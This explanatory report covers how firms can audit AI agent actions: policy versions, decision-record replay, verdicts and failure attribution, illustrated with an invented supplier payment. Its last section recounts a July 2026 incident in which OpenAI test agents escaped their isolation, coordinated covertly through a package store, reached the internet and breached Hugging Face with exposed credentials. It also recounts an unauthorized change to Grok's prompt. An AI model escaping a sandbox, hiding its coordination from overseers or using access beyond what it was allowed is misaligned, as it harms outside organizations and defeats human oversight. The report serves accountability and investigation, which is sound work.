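The firm can establish which version governed the payment only if it distinguishes when somebody approved the rule, when the rule took effect, when the engine loaded it, and when the action ran. For example, the finance director might approve version 4 on 6 March with a stated effective time of 09:00 on 10 March.

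| Time | Event | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, 16:30 | The finance director approves version 4 | Her signed approval of the text's hash |
| 10 March, 09:00 | Version 4 takes effect | The start date in the approved text |
| 12 March, 10:02 | The gateway allows the payment under version 3 | The decision record; the bank's confirmation shows that the payment went through |
| 12 March, 18:00 | The gateway loads version 4 | OPA's status report |

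Suppose the firm's rules also say that a version takes effect at the time stated in its text, even if some software hasn't loaded it. Then the version in force is the approved version with the most recent start time. At 10:02 on 12 March, version 4 was in force, but the version applied, according to the decision record, was version 3. The firm would get the wrong answer if it had only one "policy version" field and didn't say which of the two it meant.

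The approval time matters because people can backdate rules. If the finance director had approved version 4 on 13 March with a start date of 10 March, nobody could have followed it on the day of the payment. The date on a Git commit is poor evidence of when a rule was approved, because it comes from the committer's computer and the committer can change it.

A policy can be approved long before it takes effect. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system for authorizing agents' actions and tests it on scenarios based on European Union and Austrian law. The researchers copied the legal sources on 17 August 2026, but some of the rules in them don't apply until 2 December 2027. They therefore recorded both dates and applied those rules only to scenarios set after the later one.

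To prove when the gateway loaded a version, the firm needs a record from the engine itself. Open Policy Agent's *Status* describes reports that contain the active revision, the times of the last successful download and activation, and any errors. Each report covers only the most recent activation, so the firm has to keep every report to show that version 3 was active until 18:00.

These reports could also show why version 4 took 57 hours to arrive. In the example in the Open Policy Agent (OPA) documentation, OPA checks for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds, so a delay of more than two days suggests a fault. The documentation describes two ways an engine can continue with old rules. If a new bundle fails its signature check, OPA keeps the old bundle and reports the failure. If OPA restarts and can't reach the bundle server, it can load the last bundle it saved to disk. Both behaviours keep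 the gateway running, which firms usually want, but someone has to read the error reports.

The revision in the decision record is better evidence of the version applied than timestamps are. Here the payment preceded the loading by about eight hours, so a small clock error wouldn't matter. If the two events had been a second apart, the firm couldn't rely on the clocks. A large firm may also run several copies of OPA, which can load the same version at different times. The labels in the decision record identify the copy that handled the payment, so the firm should use that copy's status reports.

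Kainan and Hershman describe the same problem for coding agents. A session that never loaded the organization's rules can still produce a finished code change, and nothing in the change shows whether the rules were in force.

### Replaying the decision

With the saved inputs and the old rules, the firm can run the check again. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Historical replay applies the policy version and the time that governed the original request. Re-execution runs the current software on the saved inputs. For the Norden payment, the firm would run the saved inputs against both versions:

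| Rules | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | €8,400, no second approval | Allow |
| Version 4 | €8,400, no second approval | Hold for a second approval |

The first result matches the decision record, which confirms that version 3 produces "allow" from those inputs, but not that the inputs were true. The second result shows that the gateway would have held the payment if it had loaded version 4. The firm can't conclude that Norden would have gone unpaid, because a manager might still have approved the invoice.

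Replay gives the same result only if everything the check depends on is the same. If a rule refers to the current time, the replay has to use the time of the original check, 10:02 on 12 March. If Open Policy Agent (OPA) fetched data from the approval system during the check, the replay has to use the data it received then. OPA's record has a field for such data, intended partly for replay, but OPA leaves it out when it would make the record too large to send. The firm should therefore have the gateway look up the approvals before the check and include them in the input.

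An auditor also needs to confirm that the archived rules are genuine before using them for a replay. OPA's commands for testing rules don't check a bundle's signature, so the auditor has to check it separately.

### Comparing, trying out and withdrawing a version

The same method can show the effect of a new version before it applies. Before 10 March, the firm could have taken 200 payment requests from February and run each one against both versions. The following results are invented:

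| Result under version 3 | Result under version 4 | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | 168 |
| Allow | Hold for a second approval | 24 |
| Hold for a second approval | Hold for a second approval | 8 |
| Hold for a second approval | Allow | 0 |

The second row shows that managers would have to review 24 more payments a month. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that teams with too many low-risk requests to review may start to bypass the check. The last row should be zero, since version 4 only lowers the limit. Any other number would mean the rules contain a mistake that someone reading them might miss.

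Old requests, such as those from February, can't show how agents will respond to a new rule. For example, an agent that learns of the €5,000 limit might split an €8,400 invoice into two payments of €4,200.

A trial on live requests can reveal some of these responses. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues describe a shadow mode, in which the engine evaluates every request against the new version but blocks nothing. They recommend enforcing the new rules first for actions the firm understands well, and for others only after reviewing the differences and the extra work. During a trial, the decision record needs both results and a field showing which one the gateway enforced. Otherwise an auditor might see "hold" next to a completed payment and conclude that somebody bypassed the gateway.

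If the trial missed an error, the firm may want to return to version 3, which may be difficult. Styra, which sells software for managing OPA policies, says that engines using its service have historically loaded the newest bundle automatically. If a faulty policy reached production, customers had to prepare and publish a new one.

If the firm republishes the old rules, it should call them version 5 and give them a new start date, because reusing the label "version 3" would make it refer to two separate periods. The two versions will have the same hash, which shows that their rules are identical. Decisions made under version 4 keep their original records.

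The firm also has to decide who may withdraw a version. *NovaFabric* requires a check before a prompt or other component enters production, but exempts rollbacks to anything previously in production, which is convenient in an emergency. If the firm applied the same exemption to spending rules, somebody could restore the €10,000 limit without new approval.

### How decision records have performed in tests

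VeriWeave Govern has three possible results, which it determines in a fixed order:

- deny, if any matching rule forbids the action;
- otherwise review, if any matching rule requires it, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches;
- otherwise allow.

The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and an unfamiliar action goes to a person. Each decision record contains a hash of the whole set of policies.

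Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 artificial cases, which included forged or outdated evidence, unknown actions and policies that changed over time. They also removed individual parts of the system to measure each part's effect.

| System tested | Correct decisions | Actions wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 98.9% | 0% |
| Without policy versions and times | 91.6% | 6.7% |
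| Without priority for "deny" | 76.8% | 21.2% |
| Without evidence checks | 71.3% | 28.7% |

The first row is weak evidence because the researchers' own program determined the correct answers using the same principles as the system. The second row suggests that version tracking prevents a particular kind of error, but the 6.7 percent figure depends on how many policy changes the researchers included in the test. None of these errors came from the attack cases, even though one type of attack requested an outdated policy version. Other parts of the system presumably stopped those attacks.

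A second test used 150 scenarios based on European Union and Austrian law. Two people judged the scenarios separately and agreed on all of them, with 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave matched them in 80 percent of cases. In the other 30 cases, it sent an action to review that both people would have allowed. The researchers also gave equivalent rules to OPA and to Cedar, another policy language with its own engine, and both got the same score and made the same kind of error.

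The similar results suggest that the fault was in the rules the researchers had written, which were stricter than the people's reading of the law. Replaying those decisions would reproduce every unnecessary review. A successful replay shows that a firm's engine is consistent, but the firm still has to check whether the rules match the written policy.

The language model Gemma 4 31B made the same decision as the two people in 97.3 percent of the cases, and like the engines it allowed nothing that they would have stopped. In three of its four errors, it sent an action for review when it should have denied it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues still favour a rule-based engine for the final decision, because an auditor can't replay a model's judgment with the same certainty. The scenarios were invented, and the two people's perfect agreement suggests that most were fairly clear, so real cases may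 be harder for both approaches.

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a fuller record for systems that choose among several ways of doing a task. He calls it a decision artifact. It includes the request, the policy versions, the circumstances, all the options considered, the chosen plan, and the reasons for the choice and for each rejection. He compared a prototype's records with an admission log, which contains the result of checking a single proposed action. He asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone:

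| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again? | Yes | No |

The decision artifact contained the answers to all six questions, and the admission log contained the answers to two. But Chernov chose the questions himself, and three of the four that could not be answered from the log concern a choice among alternatives. A system that checks one proposal never makes such a choice. None of the six questions is about which policy version applied.

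The prototype's record is weaker than OPA's on that point because it includes a policy's version only in the message that explains a violation. The gateway found no violation in the Norden payment, so the prototype's record of that payment would apparently contain no version. The prototype also doesn't save the circumstances of a decision, although Chernov's own definition requires this.

Without access to the policies, Chernov reproduced the system's choice from the record in all ten decisions he tested by selecting the highest-ranked option marked as having passed. This confirms that the system chose correctly among the options recorded as having passed. To check whether those options should have passed, an auditor needs the inputs and the policy version, as in the Norden replay.

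### Rules that software cannot check

Even precise rules can be hard to express in a form that a particular engine accepts. Chernov tried to translate 49 policies that operators of computing clusters use. His original format compared one field with one value, as in "the amount is below €5,000", and could express only 3 of them. Most of the others applied to every item in a list, for example by requiring each software package to come from an approved source. After he added rules about lists, the format covered 28. The remaining policies needed features such as counting and addition. A monthly limit on the total paid to one supplier would also need addition.

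The 49 policies were written for OPA, so OPA can check them all. A firm has to establish which parts of a written policy its own engine covers. Translation can also reverse a rule's effect. Chernov's system initially allowed anything that no rule prohibited, whereas Cedar forbids anything that no rule permits. He found the mistake when he tried to translate Cedar's example policies, and says it would have inverted every policy of that kind.

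Some rules, such as "disclose nothing sensitive", have no exact translation. Kainan and Hershman point out that an engine can compare fields that already exist, such as whether a model is on an approved list, but can't determine whether something meets a requirement written in prose. If the firm had this rule, an engine could check the recipient and attachment fields of an email to Norden, but not whether the email's third paragraph reveals another supplier's sensitive prices. That depends on what the paragraph means and who already knows the prices.

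The firm could replace part of the rule with checks that software can make. For example, the gateway could block attachments labelled "confidential" and any text that contains a bank account number. The decision record should then show only that the email passed version 2 of those checks, not that it complied with the written rule, since an email could disclose a price without containing a labelled attachment or an account number.

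For the rest, the firm needs a person or a language model to judge the email. Kainan and Hershman propose a component that assesses an agent's logs against written policies, but they report no results from its use. Each judgment needs its own record of the text judged, the policy version, the name of the person or the version of the model, and the reasons given. A second judge may disagree, so this record is weaker evidence of compliance than a replay.

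### Prompts and models

A rule in a system prompt is less binding than a rule in the gateway. Suppose prompt 31 tells the payment agent to request a second approval whenever S-2 requires one. If the manifest hash matches, the firm can show that the harness gave the model this instruction on 12 March. But the match doesn't show that the model followed the instruction, and in this case the agent paid without requesting approval. The firm has to check the agent's actions against the instruction each time.

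Testing a prompt gives some evidence of how a model will respond to it, but the result applies only to the combination the firm tested. Jarmak recommends tying each test result to the version of the item tested, the version of the test and the environment in which it ran. If the provider replaces the model, the firm should rerun its tests of prompt 31, even if nobody has edited the prompt.

A provider may also change a model, or how it routes requests to models, without telling customers. *NovaFabric* notes that rerunning an old request under these conditions is a new experiment and doesn't reproduce the original run. A dated model name reduces this risk if the provider keeps each dated release unchanged, which the customer usually can't verify.

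The prompt a chatbot is using can differ from the one its company approved, as happened at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

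Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", and reports that the company reversed the change. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* puts the change at about 3:15 a.m. PST, but California was on daylight saving time in May, so the time is uncertain by an hour. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. All these explanations come from xAI.

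A record of the latest approved prompt would not have shown which prompt Grok was using after the change. If xAI's software had stored a hash of the prompt with each reply and compared it with a list of approved prompts, it could have detected the mismatch at the first reply after the change. Reviewing changes before they go live is also necessary, but review can't detect a change that bypasses it.

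After the incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where outsiders can now read them and see when the published text changes. The text is evidence of what xAI says the prompt is, but it doesn't show which prompt the company's servers have loaded, just as the text of version 4 doesn't show which rules the Norden gateway applied.

The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether this was connected to the 14 May change. A prompt hash stored with those replies would have shown whether Grok wrote them under the altered prompt. To find out whether the prompt caused them, xAI would have had to ask Grok the same questions with and without the change.

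## Deciding from the records what happened and who was responsible

To judge the Norden payment, the firm has to combine the policy version with its records of the payment, the approvals, the handoff and the agents' memory. It also needs a precise question. If the firm has told its auditor that "a person approves every payment", the auditor can't check this statement, because it doesn't specify which payments it covers or what counts as approval.

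### From a statement to a checkable claim

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable if someone has specified four elements before reaching a verdict, and if the auditor can obtain the records. The table applies these elements to the Norden payments.

| Element | Norden claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | S-2, version 4: every Norden invoice of €5,000 or more needs a second approval before payment |
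| Actions and period | The payment agent's payments of such invoices, from 09:00 on 10 March to the end of 31 March |
| Records and writers | Bank statement (the bank); approval log (the authorization server, which another team runs); harness log (the payment agent's harness); decision records (the gateway); approved policy texts (the finance department) |
| Decision rule | The conditions for each verdict, set out below |

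The claim is much narrower than the original statement because it excludes other suppliers and smaller invoices. Even a "supported" verdict wouldn't show that a person approves every payment.

The four elements are based on professional auditing. Before accepting certain engagements, an auditor asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence is available. Setting the elements early also keeps the firm from choosing convenient ones later. Otherwise, the firm could decide after the Norden payment that version 3 governed until the gateway loaded version 4, which would make the payment compliant.

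Some claims are too vague to check against any records. "Our agent is safe", for example, doesn't specify a policy, period or record. "The deployed agent is the one we documented" is easier to make checkable, because an auditor can compare the versions of the model, tools and controls in the run's records with the documented ones. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, but they suggest doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

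### Supported, contradicted and undecidable

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every covered action met a policy:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | The records establish that at least one covered action broke the policy |
| Supported | The records establish that no covered action is missing and that each one complied |
| Undecidable | The records establish neither |

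Suppose the bank statement lists 40 covered payments, and the auditor finds approvals for 39 of them. If the approval log is complete, the claim that every covered payment was approved is contradicted. If the firm has lost the log for the relevant hours, the claim is undecidable.

To support the claim, the auditor needs all 40 approvals and evidence that there was no forty-first payment. The harness log can't provide that evidence, as the example of payment C showed. So if the firm loses even one record, the auditor may be unable to support the claim, whereas a proven violation remains proven even if the firm loses records of other payments.

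A log can show that a required action, such as an approval, never happened only if the log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have taken that action. For the Norden invoice, that period runs from its arrival until 10:02 on 12 March. A configuration file that requires approvals can't replace the log, because it doesn't record payments or approvals.

When an auditor reports "undecidable", Zhao and colleagues want the auditor to name the missing record and to report a lost log as a separate fault. Otherwise a firm could benefit from losing a log that would have contradicted its claim. They leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing.

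### The verdict on the Norden payment

Suppose the firm has kept all the records described so far.

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Bank statement | Norden received €8,400 on 12 March |
| Harness log and decision record D-7719 | The payment agent requested the payment at 10:02, and the gateway allowed it under version 3 |
| Approved policy text | Version 4 had been in force since 09:00 on 10 March |
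| Approval log | Nobody gave a second approval before the payment |
| Handoff receipt R-58 and the stored message | The purchasing agent wrote that no second approval was necessary, and the receipt cites M-17 |
| Retrieval log and history of M-17 | The purchasing agent had retrieved the €10,000 limit at 10:01 |
| Gateway status reports | The gateway loaded version 4 at 18:00 |

The payment violated version 4, so the claim is contradicted. The gateway's decision to allow the payment doesn't change this, because version 4 was already in force.

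The next table removes one record at a time.

| Missing record | Finding on the payment | What the firm can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement and confirmation | Undecidable, unless the auditor trusts the harness's report of success | Whether the money moved |
| Approval log | Undecidable | Whether anyone gave a second approval |
| Approved policy text | Undecidable | Whether the limit was €5,000 or €10,000 |
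| Harness log | Violation | What the payment agent did before paying |
| Decision record | Violation | Which limit the gateway applied, except by inference from its status reports |
| Handoff receipt and message | Violation | What the purchasing agent told the payment agent |
| Retrieval log and history of M-17 | Violation | Where the €10,000 limit came from |

If the approval log is missing, the decision record still lists "no second approval" among its inputs. That entry makes a violation likely, but it shows only that the gateway found no approval. Losing two records can do more damage than losing either one. If the harness log and the decision record are both missing, the auditor might be unable to tell whether the payment agent or an employee used the firm's bank credentials.

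The memory and handoff records don't affect the finding. A firm that only wanted to detect violations would need only the bank statement, the approval log and the policy texts, as long as it could tell which payments the agent had made. But it wouldn't know what to repair, and the agents might pay the next invoice the same way.

### Mistaking a record for sufficient evidence

An auditor has to notice when a record looks complete but lacks evidence needed to answer the question. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested simple ways of judging this on 64 artificial cases. The cases covered eight kinds of record, including execution traces, delegation tokens and audit ledgers. Each kind appeared once with complete evidence and seven times with a defect, such as a missing policy or conflicting identities.

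The questions concerned who acted, on whose authority, what they did, which policy applied, the basis for the decision, the data involved, the software versions, and how strongly the evidence was verified. Under rules that Solozobov fixed beforehand, the evidence was sufficient in 8 cases and insufficient in 56. He measured how often each check wrongly accepted a case:

*overclaim rate* = cases wrongly called sufficient ÷ all cases judged

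| Check | Cases called sufficient | Wrongly | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record has a valid format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger or signed record exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four familiar kinds of document are all present | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes a validator made for its kind | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The first three checks accepted every case with a missing delegation, a missing policy or conflicting identities. In the Norden case, they might also accept a well-formed trace without the policy version.

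Solozobov also tested a program that assessed each property separately. It made no overclaims, but it classified only 56.25 percent of the properties correctly. It did no better than the document checklist at deciding whether a whole case was sufficient. Avoiding overclaims alone is easy, since a check that always returned "insufficient" would make none.

The cases are synthetic, and Solozobov deliberately chose weak checks, so the 75 percent figure doesn't show how often real auditors make this mistake. Firms can easily copy the benchmark's exercise by deleting the approval or the policy version from a test record and checking whether their own review process detects the omission.

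### Separating causes from blame

The finding of a violation doesn't explain why it happened. The two candidate causes are the old limit in M-17 and the gateway's late update. Combining the constructed results from the memory test and the policy replay gives this picture:

| | Gateway applies version 3 | Gateway applies version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| M-17 contains the €10,000 limit | Payment without a second approval in 46 of 50 runs | Gateway holds the payment |
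| M-17 contains the €5,000 limit | Payment without a second approval in 3 of 50 runs | Gateway holds any payment for which the agent hasn't obtained approval |

Correcting either fault would probably have prevented the violation. It would be arbitrary to call one of them the real cause or to assign each a percentage of the responsibility. The firm should fix both and give the agents a reliable way to look up the current policy.

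*CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents, similarly reruns a failed task while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately, where feasible. If this doesn't isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also calls, in its title, for rerunning a task with a change before blaming a failure on the agent's history.

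*CARE* also judges the model against the instructions it had at the time. By that standard, the payment agent's model followed the handoff message. Retraining it to distrust such messages might teach it to work around a fault that the firm should fix elsewhere.

A test case in *TRACE* (2026), a study of tracing failures to an agent's instructions, closely resembles the Norden payment. The researchers gave an agent an outdated instruction file with a $50,000 limit, although the current policy set the limit at $25,000. They expected the agent to send a $45,000 invoice to the ordinary payments team when it should have gone to procurement. They also expected later steps to ignore two fields showing that the invoice needed a procurement review and that approval was still pending. The error came from the old file, but the later steps had the information to catch it.

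Blame depends on people's duties as well as causes. The finance manager's message of 3 February was correct when she sent it. The finance director approved version 4 more than three days before it took effect. The gateway team's software was late, but the team may not be at fault if nobody had told it the deadline. If no one had the job of reviewing memory entries after a policy change, whoever deployed the agents without assigning that job may be responsible.

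Records of staff duties, deadlines and warnings can help settle these questions, but they usually aren't in the agents' logs. A firm that names "the purchasing agent" as responsible has only identified a component to repair. An agent can't compensate anyone or answer for a decision, so the firm still has to find the people who set it up and supervised it.

### Responsibility across several agents

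Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well records connect an action to everyone involved:

*attribution completeness* = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

*attribution chain depth* = the average length of the recovered chains

For the Norden payment, receipts R-58 and R-51 form a chain from the payment agent back to the employee. The chain leaves out the finance manager, whose message led to M-17, and the gateway team, because neither delegated the payment. The manager contributed through a memory entry and the team through a set of rules, both of which other parts of the system used. For outcomes with several contributors, Nian and colleagues recommend recovering a network of interactions. An investigator could start at the payment and follow separate links to the handoff, the memory entry and the gateway's rules.

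The task is harder when the links cross organizations. If a vendor ran the payment agent, the firm, the vendor and the bank would each have part of the evidence and might have reasons not to share it. Nian and colleagues describe reaching a joint verdict without any party seeing the whole record as an open problem. Zhao and colleagues also leave responsibility across chains of agents to future work.

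### Finding the faulty step automatically

Researchers are trying to automate part of the search for causes. In the usual test, a language model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names exactly that step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps.

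Early work relied on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system. Human experts agreed on the correct answers over several rounds. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared on this benchmark was markedly worse at finding the responsible step than at finding the responsible agent.

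Its successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which change caused the failure. But an inserted error may be easier to recognize than one an agent makes on its own.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested whether high scores on such benchmarks require real diagnosis. It compared the language model GPT-4.1 with methods that could not check one step against another.

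| Test | GPT-4.1 | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Find the inserted error in 311 Who&When Pro runs of 30 steps each | 58.8% | 100%, by judging the wording of each step in isolation |
| Find the first error in 55 natural failures from the AFTraj benchmark | 54.5% | 20.0%, by judging the wording of each turn in isolation |
| Name exactly the faulty agents in conversations from the Aegis benchmark | 20.7% | 1.5%, by blaming every agent |

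In the first test, Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, scored 57.2 percent. The simple method's perfect score shows that the inserted errors had recognizable wording. Xu and Gao also trained smaller language models on these runs. The trained models found at least 99.7 percent of the errors, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points after the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. They had apparently learned to rely on the lack of reasoning after the error in the original transcripts.

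GPT-4.1 was wrong in almost half of the 55 natural failures, which are a small sample but more relevant to an auditor. The Aegis result shows how much the scoring method matters. Under a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 percent, and a baseline that blames every agent scored 49.2 percent.

These tests also assume that the transcript contains the fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs from its test data because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

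For the Norden payment, a model given only the agents' transcripts might identify the purchasing agent's message at 10:02 as the cause. This would be a useful lead, since the message contained the old limit. But the gateway's late update would not appear in those transcripts, and M-17 was correct in the earlier task it came from. An auditor should use the model's answer to choose what to examine next, not as a finding.

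### Identifying the author without a log

If the logs are missing, the text may still contain evidence of which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues report tests of their own method, implicit execution tracing. As an agent writes, the method uses that agent's secret key to slightly change the probabilities of its possible next words, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the keys later goes through the text section by section, calculates which agent's pattern fits best, and looks for the points where the author changes.

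The researchers tested teams of four to six agents. In the main tests, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level accuracy was 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for other methods.

These last figures are low and hard to interpret. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right about 17 to 25 percent of the time. The other methods scored far below that, which suggests that the measure requires more than one correct guess. Either way, the result is too weak to support blaming a particular agent without other evidence.

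The method also works only if the firm set it up before the agents wrote the text. It might help identify the author of a long report, but the one-sentence remark about the €10,000 limit probably contains too few words for a reliable pattern. The method can't recover a missing approval or show which policy version applied. The researchers didn't test it against someone trying to erase the pattern.

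### Who reads the records, and what they can do

A critic could object that these records will produce formality without accountability. The firm would have receipts, hashes and dashboards, but managers would still approve payments without looking. Shi and DiFranzo share part of this concern, arguing that accountability requires a forum of people who can question an action, judge it and require a correction. A log can give the forum evidence but can't replace it.

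Shi and DiFranzo studied 63 public documents and found only four that clearly described a validator independent of the system it checked. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action, and it concerned AI design in general, not a running agent. One researcher did most of the coding, and no independent second coder checked it. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that detailed traces can shift work onto users, who have to prove an error after it is too late to stop it.

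Giving each record a reader with the power to act on it answers the objection. The table applies this to the Norden case.

| Reader | What they need to see | What they need the power to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the agents | Alerts, current policy versions, refused and unusual payments | Pause an agent, suspend a memory entry, stop a payment |
| Auditor | The fixed claim and the records from each writer | Obtain records, report a verdict, require a response |
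| Affected person, such as Norden's accountant | The action's identifier, the authority claimed, the responsible organization | Challenge the action and obtain a review and a remedy |

If the firm asks Norden to refund the €8,400, Norden's accountant would need more than a general feedback form, because the person answering it might have no access to the payment record and no authority to correct anything.

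Nobody can read every record, so the firm has to choose what people examine. Sampling can help with questions that require judgment, such as whether managers look at the invoices they approve. If a share *p* of the payments has a fault and an auditor examines *n* payments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty payment is approximately:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of payments are faulty, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one faulty payment, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. A single confirmed fault disproves the claim that every payment complied. Finding none in 300 suggests that the fault rate is probably below 1 percent, but it doesn't prove there were no faults. An auditor should report this estimate separately from the three verdicts, and should draw the sample from the bank statement, because a payment missing from the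 harness log can't appear in a sample of that log.

Software can check every payment against a rule with a fixed limit. Each evening, it could compare all Norden payments of €5,000 or more with the approval log and report those without a match. This would shorten the time between a violation and its discovery, which Nian and colleagues call audit detection latency. The evening check could find the 12 March payment within a few hours, while a monthly review might take weeks.

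An alert could also have prevented the payment. A program that compared the gateway's active rules with the policy in force would have found the mismatch on the morning of 10 March, about 49 hours before the agent paid Norden. The firm would have had to send the alert to someone with the authority to suspend payments until the gateway loaded version 4.

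## What investigators learned from the logs of real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and used flaws in that store to reach the internet. They then entered Hugging Face with credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and went on to exploit weaknesses in the company's systems.

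Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated, as did a small team from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research firm Redwood Research. The three groups had different records to work with.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 events in the attacker's action log. The company's later technical timeline gives about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 9 to 13 July, according to long extracts reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, added up the daily totals and got 17,613.

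These are only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number is probably higher. The agents had taken over a rented computing environment at another company and used it as a base, and most of the evidence came from there. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's staff retrieved "some of the agent logs" from that environment. They matched the commands in those logs with entries in Hugging Face's own platform logs. The agents' logs contained the attempts, most of which failed, and the platform logs helped show which had an effect.

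Hugging Face used language models to build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Any organization that expects to analyse such logs should check beforehand that its model will process them.

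The log supported some conclusions better than others. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agent sent to cloud services used a setting that only simulates the action. That claim can be checked against the recovered commands, but his broader impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" is an inference about intent. According to OpenAI, the agents did make some real changes, modifying a private code repository and starting new workloads on connected clusters.

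Hugging Face also had to infer what the agents had taken. One version of its timeline describes the customer content they accessed as challenge solutions in five datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a more cautious version, in which the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to such challenges.

### How the two companies' records came together

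On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it or who was running the model. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems led its staff to investigate an ExploitGym run. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at an outside company. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found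 out it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

The match depended on details that happened to survive in both companies' records. It helped that both companies had preserved their evidence and were willing to compare it. A shared correlation identifier would have made the match easier, but an intruder has no reason to send one. Access tokens that name the agent wouldn't have helped, because these agents were using other people's credentials.

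### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

The third investigation had the most detailed records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The investigators also received the contents of the board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

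| Record | Size | Estimated coverage | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's recovered log | About 17,600 actions | Unknown | Only some of the agents' logs survived |
| Message board | Over 70,000 messages and files | At least 95% of the agents' messages through the package store, by OpenAI's estimate | Messages sent through other services |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | Resets erased recent steps; some transcripts end early |

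To check the transcripts' coverage, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one.

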